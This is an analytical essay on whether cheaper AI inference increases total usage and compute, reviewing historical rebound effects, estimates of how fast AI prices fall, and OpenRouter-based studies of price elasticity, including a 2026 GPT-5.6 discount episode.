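Total electricity use also rose as computing became more efficient. Bashir, Irwin and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable Computing*, cite Jonathan Koomey's estimate that the computation done per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.57 years from the 1950s to 2010, which is roughly an 80-fold improvement per decade. For electricity use to rise over the same period, the amount of computation had to grow even faster than efficiency.

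Neither comparison isolates the response to price. People also bought more computers because programmers wrote useful software and networks connected the machines. Some of that growth was still a response to price rather than a shift in demand, because much of the software would have been useless at the old prices. Nobody would have made a phone with billions of transistors at 1970 transistor prices. The long-run record therefore makes a high elasticity plausible but doesn't provide an estimate of it.

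Data centres in the 2010s are the usual counterexample to backfire. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that their electricity use would double if past trends continued. Later analyses found that it rose by only 24 percent from 2005 to 2010 and by 4 percent from 2010 to 2014. Eric Masanet and co-authors estimated in Science in 2020 that data centres worldwide used about 6 percent more electricity in 2018 than in 2010 while doing about six times the work. Bashir and colleagues call this the most optimistic of several widely differing estimates.

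Even if the near-flat electricity figure is right, it is weaker evidence against backfire than it looks. Electricity per unit of work fell about 5.7-fold (6 ÷ 1.06). If the efficiency gains caused all the growth in work, the rebound ratio would be 1.07, a slight backfire. If instead the work would have grown 2.4-fold anyway and the gains caused a further 2.4-fold rise, electricity use would have grown 2.4-fold without the gains, and the ratio would be about 0.3. Both cases fit the totals, so a forecaster can't infer from them how strongly demand responded.

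The savings also came largely from a one-time change. Companies moved their computing from small server rooms to cloud providers' huge data centres, which keep machines busier and waste less power on cooling. Google's data centres draw about 1.1 units of electricity for each unit that reaches the computing equipment, compared with an industry average of about 1.57. The ratio cannot go below 1, so better cooling and power supply could save Google at most another 9 percent of that electricity. Most AI inference already runs in large modern data centres, so further savings will have to come mainly from chips and software.

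Sharma (2024) takes the opposite view of the same industry in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing*. Electricity use rose 3.7-fold at Google's data centres between 2016 and 2022 and 2.5-fold at data centres worldwide. The worldwide figure is hard to reconcile with Masanet's estimate that use was nearly flat up to 2018, even if it grew quickly afterwards. Google's total also includes work that moved from other companies' server rooms, where it was already using electricity.

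Sharma explains the growth with a model borrowed from thermodynamics. A more efficient cloud company earns more revenue per unit of energy and spends it on expansion, which uses more energy. As the model predicts, electricity use at Google and Meta was proportional to each company's total revenue to date. But the two would rise together in any growing company. In the model's equations, greater efficiency always speeds up the growth of energy use, so Sharma assumes backfire rather than demonstrating it. A forecast for AI needs an estimate of how customers respond to price, which Sharma doesn't provide.

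### Why the outcomes differed, and where AI fits

Saturation helps explain why the rebound was low for heating in rich countries and high for lighting among the Indian villagers, who had gone without it for most of the evening. Chat use of AI can saturate too, because a person can read only so many answers in a day, but software agents that work unattended do not have that limit.

New uses can make demand more elastic even in an old market. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that very poor light relieves the darkness only a little, but beyond some threshold people can work, study and meet at night. Long agent runs may have a similar threshold, at the price where they become cheaper than the staff time they replace. The comparison with lighting is weaker where agents go unused because they can't do the job. If use grows because a new model can do it, that growth is a shift in demand rather than a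 response to lower prices.

Demand can respond strongly to price even when a good takes up little of people's budgets. Light took only about 1 percent of an average British income before the mid-nineteenth century, and about 2 percent around 1850, yet its elasticity was above 1. Sorrell expects smaller rebounds where energy is a small part of total costs, but for light, the fall in price relative to everything else seems to have mattered more. Over the nineteenth century the price of light fell about 30-fold, while the cost of passenger transport fell threefold and the cost of heating fell by 40 percent. AI often has to be compared with wages, which have not fallen like token prices. A firm that spends little on AI today could therefore still respond strongly to lower prices if tokens can replace paid work.

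AI products may differ most in the costs of using them besides tokens. In an American field trial, 98 households received washing machines that used 48 percent less energy per wash. The households washed only 5.6 percent more clothes, probably because their own time made up 80 to 90 percent of the cost of doing laundry. An AI answer that somebody has to read and check is similar, because it also takes a person's time. Testing an agent's work automatically saves most of that time, so demand should then respond more strongly to the price of tokens.

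For AI as a whole, the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of driving and heating is therefore probably too low. British lighting is a better comparison, with 0.4 to 0.9 for uses already part of daily life and 1.2 to 1.7 for those still spreading. A market elasticity between about 0.5 and 1.5 is a reasonable starting guess until we have direct evidence from AI. That range includes the break-even points for both spending and compute, so we can't tell from history alone whether cheaper inference will backfire.

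## How fast is inference getting cheaper?

A forecast of AI use depends on the size of the price fall as well as the elasticity. Published estimates of the fall range from 17 percent a year to thirteenfold a year or more. At an elasticity of 0.8, a 17 percent fall would raise use by 16 percent, while a thirteenfold fall would raise it nearly eightfold. The estimates differ mainly because researchers hold different things constant. Some track the price of doing tasks of a fixed difficulty, some track the price of the same model over time, and others use an average price, which holds neither constant.

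### The cheapest way to reach a given score

The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured it using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They took the research group Epoch AI's counts of the tokens each model used on each benchmark and multiplied them by the lowest price per token that any provider charged at the time, which they found in archived web pages of the testing company Artificial Analysis. This gives the cost of running the whole test, which can be high even for a model with cheap tokens if it needs far more of them.

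They dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. Among the rest, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on a graduate-level science test between April 2024 and November 2025. It fell 4.7-fold a year on a test of repairing real software and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. They summarize the decline as 5- to 10-fold a year. The 90 percent interval for science runs from 2.4- to 11.5-fold, and the software estimate rests on so few models that it is consistent with no decline.

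When they included every model, the annual fall was only 3.8-fold in science and 7.0-fold in mathematics. They suspect developers built many of the extra models for other goals, such as quick replies, which would make these models look like poor value on the tests.

Epoch AI's own estimate is of a faster decline. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, break this decline down into 7- to 10-fold a year for the games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

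Prices also fall faster when a capability is new. Just after a model first reaches a given score, the cost of matching it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar spread, with prices falling 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of science scores and 1.7-fold a year for those in the lowest.

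This probably explains much of the disagreement, since a sample full of recent breakthroughs will show a faster decline. An earlier Epoch estimate of the decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, according to the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. Gundlach and colleagues say the older figures were also high because they were based on prices per token, which ignore the extra tokens that reasoning models need, and because they included the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

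One of Epoch's examples also shows that the price of a fixed capability can fall without technical progress. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on the science test for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, did as well for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. But according to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent on July 30, 2026, five weeks after announcing the model. At the original price of $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 would buy at most 67 tokens, hardly enough to reason through a PhD-level question, compared with up to 333 at the reduced price. The 725-fold fall therefore very likely includes a fivefold cut in the price of a model that was already on sale.

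### Three price trends on one marketplace

In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) used data from the OpenRouter marketplace to reconstruct each model's weekly token sales from February 2024 to October 2026. They then added each model's posted price and a capability score estimated from many benchmarks. With capability held constant, the price fell 71 percent a year, or about 3.4-fold. But the posted prices of models already on sale, weighted by tokens, rose about 11 percent a year, and the average price paid fell only 17 percent.

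A made-up market shows how all three can be true. A standard model costs $2 per million tokens and a top model costs $10. Buyers split their tokens equally between them, so the average price is $6. A year later, one new model matches the old top model for $2.90, and another outperforms it for $10. The price of the old top model's capability has fallen by 71 percent, although neither old model's price has changed. If buyers now send 70 percent of their tokens to the $2.90 model and the rest to the new $10 model, the average price is $5.03, only 16 percent lower than before.

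The decline comes from new models entering the market, not from price cuts on old ones. On OpenRouter, the posted price of a closed model, one whose developer does not release it for others to run, changes in fewer than 5 percent of months. The ten best-selling models account for 88 percent of revenue in the median week, so a price rise on one or two popular models may be enough to push up the token-weighted figure.

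*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports the same pattern in the posted prices of 496 models, starting in January 2025. Prices of models already on the market barely changed in the months when the capability-adjusted index fell. Half of the index's total change came in February and September 2025, and the September fall disappears without that month's new releases.

The adjusted index falls by about 40 percent a year, more slowly than the one by Zhang and colleagues. Other versions of the calculation give rates from 29 to 59 percent, depending partly on whether six doubtful reference models are included. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. The annual rate is an average over long pauses and sudden drops, so a projection from a single half-year could be misleading.

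When lower prices come from new models, only buyers who switch to those models benefit. On OpenRouter, a leading model's share of revenue halves within about twelve weeks, and newer models from other developers take most of the lost share. Zhang and colleagues warn that OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to change models, and that large companies with tested systems probably switch more slowly.

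Buyers may also have paid less than the OpenRouter average price, which Demirer and colleagues found to be roughly level in 2025. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) points out that this average is a list price weighted by tokens. It therefore leaves out the large discount that providers give for rereading stored text.

Agents can benefit a lot from this discount. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* (2026), agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used an average of 12.7 million input tokens per scenario in one set of experiments. About 12.6 million of those were stored text, for which OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price. Each scenario cost about $17, but would have cost $130 without the discount.

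As agents reread more stored text, the average price paid can fall quickly even if list prices stay the same. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's average price fell 83 percent between January and November 2026, far more than the 17 percent a year over the longer period.

### The price of always having the best model

The best-scoring model became 3 to 18 times more expensive to run each year, though this range is rough because only five to seven models set records on each test. In an example Gundlach and colleagues give to explain the increase, inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a 1 percent better score takes 100 times as much of it, so the best score costs 10 times as much as before.

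Suppose a law firm always uses the best model and pays $1 to check a contract. A year later, the best model costs $3 per contract, while last year's quality is available for 20 cents. The firm pays three times as much per check even though the fixed-capability price has fallen fivefold. Because the extra spending buys better checks and is not a response to a lower price, it counts as a demand shift in a rebound calculation. The firm's compute per contract may well have more than tripled, since each unit of compute has probably become cheaper.

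How much extra such a buyer pays to be early depends on the task. In mathematics, models costing 10 cents per test run caught up with those costing a dollar in about three months. Progress in science relied more on spending, and scores among the best-value models improved only about half as fast when the cost of the test was held fixed.

Epoch AI has argued that high inference costs may not last, because the cost of any given capability falls so quickly. This decline helps a buyer whose needs stay the same, but not one who switches to each new best model.

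Buyers can also choose a model's effort setting, which affects how many tokens it uses. In *Jevons Paradox in AI*, Dubach (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which cost about $10 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests at maximum effort and used about a tenth as many tokens at low effort. A company can therefore use a leading model for everything and reserve maximum effort for the few jobs that need it.

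### Price cuts and a more expensive top tier in 2026

Prices of at least some popular existing models fell in the second half of 2026. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol in June at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. By September the price was $2 and $10, according to *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), and *AgentDoG2* (2026) lists the later GPT-6.1 Sol at the same price in November. Luna's price fell from $1 and $6 to $0.20 and $1.20. Anthropic had introduced Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10 as a temporary offer, but was still charging that price in September.

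Meanwhile OpenAI added a more expensive tier, GPT-6 Astra, at $10 for input and $50 for output. Its input price is twice Sol's launch price and five times Sol's current one. Customers who switch from Sol to Astra pay more per token than Sol cost at launch, even though Sol is now much cheaper.

The cost of using a model can also rise while its list price stays the same. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 earlier in the year, it kept the price per token but changed how the model splits text into tokens. The same text then came to 32 to 45 percent more tokens, according to TheRouter's *AI Cost Increases 2026* (2026).

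Fortune (2026) cites payment data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, showing that the effective price businesses actually paid fell 38 percent for OpenAI and 22 percent for Anthropic between August 1 and early September. Effective prices can fall when providers cut list prices, but also when customers switch to cheaper models or reuse more stored text. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that several public price indexes fell in the months before late October, though none covers the whole market.

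Even in this period, most list prices did not change. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) tracked 421 paid models for 90 days from August 22 and found that 76 percent kept the same price throughout. Of the 732 price changes it counted, 97 percent were on open-weight models, which several companies can host and sell. Four in ten changes returned a model to an earlier price, so the number of changes greatly overstates the decline.

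Competition seems to explain at least part of Luna's price cut. OpenAI's own chart, which Woolf reproduces, suggests that at its old price Luna would have been worse value than the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI's engineers may also have made Luna cheaper to run, but a fivefold improvement in five weeks would be remarkable. If OpenAI made most of the cut by accepting a lower margin, the compute used per token fell little.

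### How much of the fall saves compute?

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall in prices between better algorithms, better chips and competition. The break-even elasticities for compute given earlier come from this split. On the science test, the cost of reaching a given score fell 4.6-fold a year among open-weight models and 5.3-fold a year among all models. The researchers attribute the difference, a factor of about 1.15, to competition. Dividing the 4.6-fold fall by the yearly improvement in chips leaves a 3.2-fold fall a year from better algorithms.

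In mathematics, competition accounts for a 2.5-fold fall in price and algorithms for a 3.3-fold fall. On a log scale, competition's share of the total fall is 37 percent in mathematics but only 9 percent in science. There were too few open-weight results to make the same split for software repair.

"Algorithms" here includes better training data, small models trained to imitate larger ones, and designs that run only part of a model for each token. All of these can reduce the compute a task needs.

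Gundlach and colleagues' figure for chips looks slightly too high. They cite Robi Rahman of Epoch AI, who found that performance per dollar improves by around 30 percent a year, which would make compute 1.3 times cheaper. But they calculate as if the cost fell by 30 percent, which makes it 1.43 times cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which reuses their results, gives the hardware gain as 1.3-fold. Using 1.3 raises the algorithmic gain to about 3.5-fold in science and 3.6-fold in mathematics, and raises the break-even elasticities for compute from 0.70 and 0.48 to 0.76 and 0.52. Neither hardware figure accounts for how chip rents change when chips are scarce.

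The threefold gain itself is more doubtful. It depends on looking only at the best-value models. Among all open-weight models, the cost of a given science score fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper chips alone would produce. Gundlach and colleagues also compare their result with a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency found in another study, but that gain was spread over 2023 to 2025, or only about 1.8-fold a year. However, *Efficiency vs Capability* describes the threefold figure as much lower than other measures of efficiency progress. The 90 percent interval for science is wide, from 1.5- to 6.8-fold.

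Margins are also hard to observe. If the companies that host open-weight models accepted thinner margins during the period, the method would count that as algorithmic progress. Nils Lehr, commenting on the summary by Roodman and Bye, made a related objection to Epoch's estimate: AI companies have been making large losses with investors' money, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy. He expected the decline to look much flatter with those losses added back. Any part of the fall that comes from a subsidy could also reverse when the subsidy ends, unlike the part that comes from running models more efficiently.

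### Which rate belongs in a rebound calculation?

An elasticity describes how use responds to price when quality is held constant, so the price to use is that of a fixed level of capability, preferably per completed task. The average price paid and the cost of the best model don't hold quality constant. The posted price of a model that stays on the market does, but it misses nearly all of the decline.

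If price is measured per task, quantity must be measured in tasks too. Suppose the price of a task falls 5-fold, people run 4 times as many tasks, and each task takes twice as many tokens because newer models reason for longer, so token use grows 8-fold. Dividing the logarithm of token growth by the logarithm of the fall in task price gives an elasticity of 1.29, which would wrongly imply that spending rose. Using the growth in tasks instead gives 0.86, which is consistent with the actual fall in spending of one fifth.

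Dubach has this problem when comparing the growth in Google's token count with the fixed-capability price estimates. The two change at about the same rate, but Dubach acknowledges that Google doesn't sell its tokens at fixed-capability prices.

A 3- to 5-fold fall in price each year is a sensible central estimate for work that AI already does routinely. That range includes Zhang and colleagues' 3.4-fold, the MIT figure of 3.8-fold for all models on the science test, and Epoch's 4.7-fold for two-year-old capabilities. Epoch's 13-fold average suits newer capabilities and buyers who always find the cheapest adequate model. The 75-fold rate right after a breakthrough should carry little weight, because few people have built anything that depends on the new capability by then.

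If prices fall faster, the break-even elasticity for compute also falls, unless compute per task falls faster too. If the price of a task falls 13-fold and the compute it needs falls 3-fold, total compute rises at any elasticity above 0.43. If the price falls only 5-fold, with the same 3-fold fall in compute per task, the threshold is 0.68.

| Measure | Annual rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
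| Lowest cost of a given test score | Falls 5- to 13-fold | How much cheaper is a fixed task for a buyer who always picks the best value? |
| OpenRouter price with capability held constant | Falls 71% (3.4-fold) | How much cheaper are tokens from an equally capable model? |
| Posted price of models already on sale | Rises about 11% | What happens to a buyer who never switches? |
| Average price paid per token | Falls 17% | How does a given growth in tokens translate into spending? |
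| Cost of running the best model | Rises 3- to 18-fold | What does a buyer pay to stay at the frontier? |
| Compute for a given test score | Falls about 3-fold | How much compute would be saved if use stayed the same? |

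## How strongly does demand respond when only the price changes?

Judging by the history of other technologies, the market elasticity of AI could be anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 1.5. Since late 2025 several economists have tried to measure the response to price directly, nearly always with data from the OpenRouter marketplace. Most of their estimates for a single model or seller lie between 0.7 and 1.1. The elasticity of the whole market over days or weeks is probably lower than these estimates, and nobody has yet measured it over years.

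### Better models cost more and sell more

Comparing models of different quality can hide the effect of price on demand. For example, a weak model might cost $1 per million tokens and a strong one $10, with buyers using the same number of tokens from each. This comparison gives an elasticity of zero, because the strong model's quality happens to offset its higher price. But if the elasticity for a model of fixed quality is 0.7, the strong model would sell five times as many tokens at $1.

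*State of AI* (2026), by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, compares price and use across the models on OpenRouter's marketplace. A 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07, and the report describes demand as inelastic overall. The comparison doesn't hold quality constant, so the response to price alone could be many times larger.

They also saw some evidence of the Jevons paradox in a group of cheap, capable models, which people built into many products and used with longer texts. That evidence is probably biased in the opposite direction, overstating how much total demand responds to price, because some of those tokens would otherwise have gone to other models.

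The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) gives an even more misleading raw figure, based on data from customers who call Anthropic's models from their own software. Tasks that cost 1 percent more were 3 percent more common. After the researchers controlled for each task's characteristics, a 1 percent higher cost was associated with 0.29 percent less use. They call this a preliminary exploration. It also doesn't quite measure the response to price, since a task can cost more simply because it needs more tokens, and long tasks may be rare for other reasons.

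### The same model from different sellers

One way to hold quality constant is to compare companies that sell the same model. Some open-weight models have more than 20 hosts on OpenRouter, often at very different prices. Demirer and colleagues collected 32,539 daily observations of how many tokens a host served with a given model. They related this number to the host's price for input text, speed, delay before answering and the longest text it accepts.

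They ran the calculation three times with increasingly strict comparisons:

| What the comparison holds constant | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Each model's demand on each day, and lasting differences between hosts | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The elasticity doubles when the comparison is limited to hosts of the same model, which shows how much differences in quality had hidden the response to price. The strictest estimate also allows for possible differences in quality between cheap and expensive hosts that the data don't show. It relies on cases where some hosts change their prices, or enter or leave the market, while others keep selling the same model.

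The estimate of 1.11 has a standard error of 0.22, which gives a 95 percent range of about 0.7 to 1.5. Because that range includes 1, the data don't show whether demand is elastic, even for one host.

Part of the measured response may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from buyers, because users can let it choose a host and it favours cheap ones. Prices may also react to demand. A host with idle chips might cut its price just when few customers are coming, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully remove this problem. They found a sign of a similar problem in the speed data, where faster service went with slightly lower demand, probably because hosts slow down when busy. Leaving out the speed and delay measures made little difference to the price estimate.

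An elasticity of 1.11 is surprisingly low. If the product is the same everywhere, a host that undercuts the others should take most of the business. Presumably some buyers care about reliability or data handling, and others haven't noticed the lower price or got round to switching. The estimate would therefore miss much of the switching that would follow if the price stayed low for months.

### From one seller to the whole market

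When one model gets cheaper, its extra use comes partly from other models and partly from new demand for AI. Only the new demand counts toward the market elasticity, e. Let m be the model's share of all spending on AI. Let s, which measures how readily buyers switch, be the percentage by which a model's use grows relative to the market when its price falls by 1 percent relative to the average. Now suppose the model's price falls by 1 percent.

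1. The average price of AI falls by m percent.
2. The model is 1 − m percent cheaper relative to that average, so its use grows by s(1 − m) percent relative to the market.
3. AI as a whole is m percent cheaper, so total use grows by e·m percent, and the model gets its part of that growth.

Adding the two effects gives

own elasticity = s(1 − m) + e·m

The table shows the own elasticity for two very different markets, with s set to 2 in both.

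| Model's share of the market (m) | Own elasticity if e = 0.5 | Own elasticity if e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| 30% | 1.55 | 1.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.50 |

For a model with 2 percent of the market, the own elasticity is almost the same whether cheaper AI cuts total spending or raises it. The two cases differ by 0.02, about a tenth of the standard error in the study of hosts. A researcher can't infer e from the own elasticity without knowing s almost exactly.

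The formula does set an upper limit on e. The own elasticity is an average of s and e, so e must be below it if buyers switch between sellers more readily than they take up or give up AI. Demirer and colleagues reason this way. They estimate an elasticity barely above 1 for a single host and take market elasticities to be substantially smaller, so they doubt that lower prices raise total spending in the short run.

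The assumption about switching is reasonable because moving to another host of the same model is much easier than doing without AI. The ceiling is less certain. If 1.11 is too low because many buyers had not yet reacted, so is the ceiling, and the market elasticity could still be slightly above 1.

Total use on OpenRouter can't stand in for the whole market either. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* puts OpenRouter's share of the world's token use at about 2 percent. If all its prices fell at once, some of the extra tokens would come from customers who had been buying directly from developers such as Google or OpenAI.

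Releases of cheap new models give a rough indication of how much they expand the market. Demirer and colleagues tracked use for 20 days before and after several releases. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model, in February 2025, total use on OpenRouter grew in step with use of the new model, and popular rivals lost little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model that Anthropic released the same month, replaced its predecessor almost token for token. This fits the idea that cheap models open up new uses while better models replace older ones. But the data would look the same if a large customer had joined OpenRouter that month. Most releases also had no visible effect on total use beyond its existing growth trend.

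### Estimates from the whole range of models

Closed models usually have a single price, so researchers can't compare hosts. Researchers have to use either price changes over time or price differences between models, and both methods have problems.

In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis at New York University, Lisk (2026) first looked at price changes over time. Individual models' prices hardly changed in the 27 weeks of data from August 2025 to February 2026, and those changes accounted for only 0.02 percent of all price variation. Lisk therefore combined the models into 20 groups, each containing one company's flagship, mid-range or low-cost models, and used each group's average price. Changes over time then accounted for about 23 percent of the variation.

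The groups' own-price elasticity averaged 0.78. But a group's average price can fall without any price cut, as can the average price paid across OpenRouter. To limit this problem, Lisk used only the price variation that the number and quality of competing models predict. This works if competition affects a group's sales only through the group's price and its position among similar models, an assumption that is hard to check.

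The method also needs an estimate of how many tokens buyers could have bought on OpenRouter but didn't, which nobody observes. Lisk assumed that potential demand was twice actual use. Assuming 1.5 times instead raises the elasticity from 0.78 to 1.10, which is enough to change the result from inelastic to elastic demand.

Lisk doesn't give a market elasticity, but the model implies one. If every price falls by 1 percent, total use rises by about 0.1 percent, which is the model's price coefficient (0.211) times the share of potential demand that OpenRouter doesn't serve (0.5). Lisk assumed that share, so this is poor evidence that market demand is so inelastic. The calculation also leaves out any growth common to all products in a given week, which is where the effect of a general price fall would show up.

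Zhang and colleagues studied individual models, relying mostly on price differences between them. Their main sample has 11,004 weekly observations of 261 models from February 2024 to May 2026. They held constant each model's capability, speed and maximum text length, whether it reasons before answering, whether its weights are open, and who developed it. They estimated a typical model's own-price elasticity at about 0.7.

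This estimate depends on how well the capability score captures what buyers want. On a smaller set of 93 models, the price coefficient was 0.36 with the paper's own score and 0.68 with Epoch AI's. For a model with a small market share, this coefficient is almost the same as the elasticity. A forecaster would draw very different conclusions from the two values, although the standard errors are large enough that the difference could be due to chance.

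Economists often deal with unmeasured quality by finding an instrument, something that changes prices without otherwise affecting demand. A tax on only some sellers might qualify. Zhang and colleagues tried the release of DeepSeek's cheap V3 and R1 models around January 2025, expecting it to put the most pressure on the models that were most expensive by comparison. But rivals' posted prices barely moved. When the researchers repeated the calculation for every eight-week window in their data, the result for the weeks after DeepSeek's release was typical. The instrument was only reflecting that some models cost more than others.

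The researchers also tried, as an instrument, the prices outside hosts charge for models of similar size, which should reflect the cost of chips and software. Those prices help explain why one model costs more than another, but not why a given model's price changes. The researchers say neither instrument provides the kind of price variation that an experiment would. If expensive models have advantages that the capability score doesn't measure, 0.7 is too low.

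An elasticity of 0.7 also looks too low given developers' profits. At that elasticity, a developer that raised its price by 10 percent would lose about 6 percent of its sales, so its revenue would grow by 3 percent while its serving costs fell. It would therefore profit from raising the price until demand became elastic. For a company that maximizes profit on a single model, the gross margin, meaning the share of the price left after the cost of serving, equals 1 divided by the elasticity. The median gross margin that the researchers use is 73 percent, which implies an elasticity of about 1.4.

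| Source of the estimate in Zhang and colleagues | Price coefficient | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Price differences between models | 0.69 | Expensive models may be better in unmeasured ways |
| The same, with a developer's own models as closer substitutes | 0.94 | The same |
| Changes in the list price of closed models | 0.87 | Few price changes, and sales were already shifting before them |
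| Gross margins, for a model priced on its own | 1.39 | Developers may not be maximizing current profit |
| Gross margins, for a developer pricing its models together | 1.87 | The same |

The figures based on margins are doubtful because AI companies may accept lower profits now to win customers. In the Toulouse School of Economics interview *How should AI be priced?* (2026), the economist Alex Smolin notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge software developers a simple price per token with no volume discounts. In his theory, a company prices this way when it puts adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit. Its price is then lower than the formula assumes, and the thinner margin makes demand look more elastic than it is. The true elasticity for a single model may well lie between 0.7 and 1.4.

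None of these figures is a market elasticity. Zhang and colleagues explain each model's share of tokens relative to a group of alternatives that includes free versions of AI models. A buyer who switches from a paid model to a free one still uses AI, and shares don't measure growth in total use.

### Short run and long run

Buyers also reacted slowly to changes in list price. When the price of a closed model changed by at least 10 percent, the estimated elasticity of its share was 0.06 after one week, 0.63 after eight weeks and 0.89 after twelve. There were only 23 such changes, so the margins of error are wide. The models also tended to gain share in the month before a price cut, so some of the later gain may have happened without the cut.

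Zhang and colleagues found the same delay in other data. About 12 percent of the remaining adjustment happens each week, so half of the full adjustment takes five and a half weeks. A buyer has to test another model on its own work and adapt its software before benefiting from a lower price. Large buyers recover that cost within weeks, while small ones may never do so. Allowing for this delay, the researchers estimate the full response to a list-price change at 0.87, with a range from 0.36 to 1.49.

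Business customers elsewhere probably react even more slowly. In Microsoft Azure's data, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in a given month, and most of the others did over 90 percent of their work with one model.

Twelve weeks is enough time to change models, but not to redesign a product or a department around cheap AI. Demirer and colleagues therefore leave the long-run response open. Firms take time to decide whether and how much to use AI, so price falls that persist from year to year could greatly increase use even if daily price changes do not. They note that the huge growth in token use is consistent with this. That growth is equally consistent with better models attracting more users at any price, so we can't use it to estimate the long-run elasticity.

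A good test would compare similar customers who face different prices for a year or more. Developers generally charge the same price to everyone who buys by the token, so such differences don't arise on their own. A lasting tax on AI use in one country, or a long discount for randomly chosen firms, would come closer to such a test.

In the study of American driving discussed earlier, the long-run elasticity was about five times the short-run one. If AI followed the same pattern, a short-run market elasticity of 0.3 would grow to 1.5. A forecast for the next few months should therefore assume a market elasticity below 1. For a forecast several years ahead, the OpenRouter studies give little reason to narrow the historical range of 0.5 to 1.5.

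### The GPT-5.6 discounts of summer 2026

OpenAI soon provided a much larger price change than any in those studies. Three versions of GPT-5.6 went on sale on July 9, 2026: Sol, the most capable; Terra, in the middle; and Luna, the cheapest. From July 27 to August 14, OpenRouter buyers got half off Terra and Luna but paid full price for Sol. On July 30, OpenAI also cut its list prices by 80 percent for Luna and 20 percent for Terra (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). The half-price offer applied on top of these cuts, so for its remaining 16 days, OpenRouter buyers paid 90 percent less for Luna than at launch and 60 percent less for Terra.

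OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the offer with the daily average for July 8 to 26. The changes in spending and the apparent elasticities below follow from its figures.

| Model | Price compared with launch | Daily tokens | Daily spending | Apparent elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 50%, then 40% | 5.6-fold | 2.2- to 2.3-fold | 1.9–2.0 |
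| Luna | 50%, then 10% | 13.8-fold | 1.4- to 2.3-fold | 1.1–1.4 |
| Sol | 100% | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold | none |

The ranges depend on how much of the use occurred in the first three days, before the list-price cut. The high end assumes buyers used the same amount every day, and the low end assumes nearly all the use came after July 30. The calculation also assumes the mix of input, output and stored text stayed the same.

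Spending rose on both discounted models, so demand for each was elastic. Sol's price didn't change, so it serves as a comparison. Adjusting for Sol's 1.1-fold growth lowers the apparent elasticities by only about 0.1.

But Sol is an imperfect comparison. Some of its customers may have moved to Terra or Luna, which would have slowed its growth. The models had also been on sale for less than three weeks when the offer began, and new models usually gain users in their first weeks even at a constant price. Luna and Terra might have grown faster than Sol even without the offer. Because the offer was temporary, customers also had a reason to bring work forward.

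Terra and Luna's combined share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7 percent to 7.8 percent. OpenRouter concludes that roughly three quarters of that gain, 5.3 percentage points, came from other companies' models. Another 1.9 points came from other OpenAI models (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

Rivals can lose share even when nobody leaves them, because shares have to add up to 100 percent. If a marketplace handles 100 tokens and Luna brings in 8 new ones, rivals' share falls although they serve as many tokens as before. The fall in rivals' share therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the extra tokens replaced use of their models. Use of most other companies' models rose slightly during the offer, though Anthropic's did not.

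OpenAI's total use on OpenRouter nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1 to 12.4 percent, so total use of the marketplace grew by less than about 15 percent between the two periods. Because the marketplace had been growing fast for years, much of this growth might have happened without the offer. Work that customers would otherwise have given to other models could account for anywhere from very little to nearly all of the extra Terra and Luna use.

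The formula leads to the same conclusion. The two models started with 0.7 percent of tokens, a share far too small for e to be estimated from their own elasticity. A 13.8-fold rise in Luna's use is compatible with a market elasticity well below 1.

The price response is even harder to estimate from use after August 14, when the half-price offer ended and the price of both models doubled. Of the more than 100,000 customers who had used them during the offer, 32 percent used them again in the next six days, and 18 percent used them at least as much as before. Yet average daily use was 1.38 times its level during the offer. In a post on X, OpenRouter (2026) attributed most of the increase to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. Treating the increase as a response to price would imply that people buy more when the price doubles.

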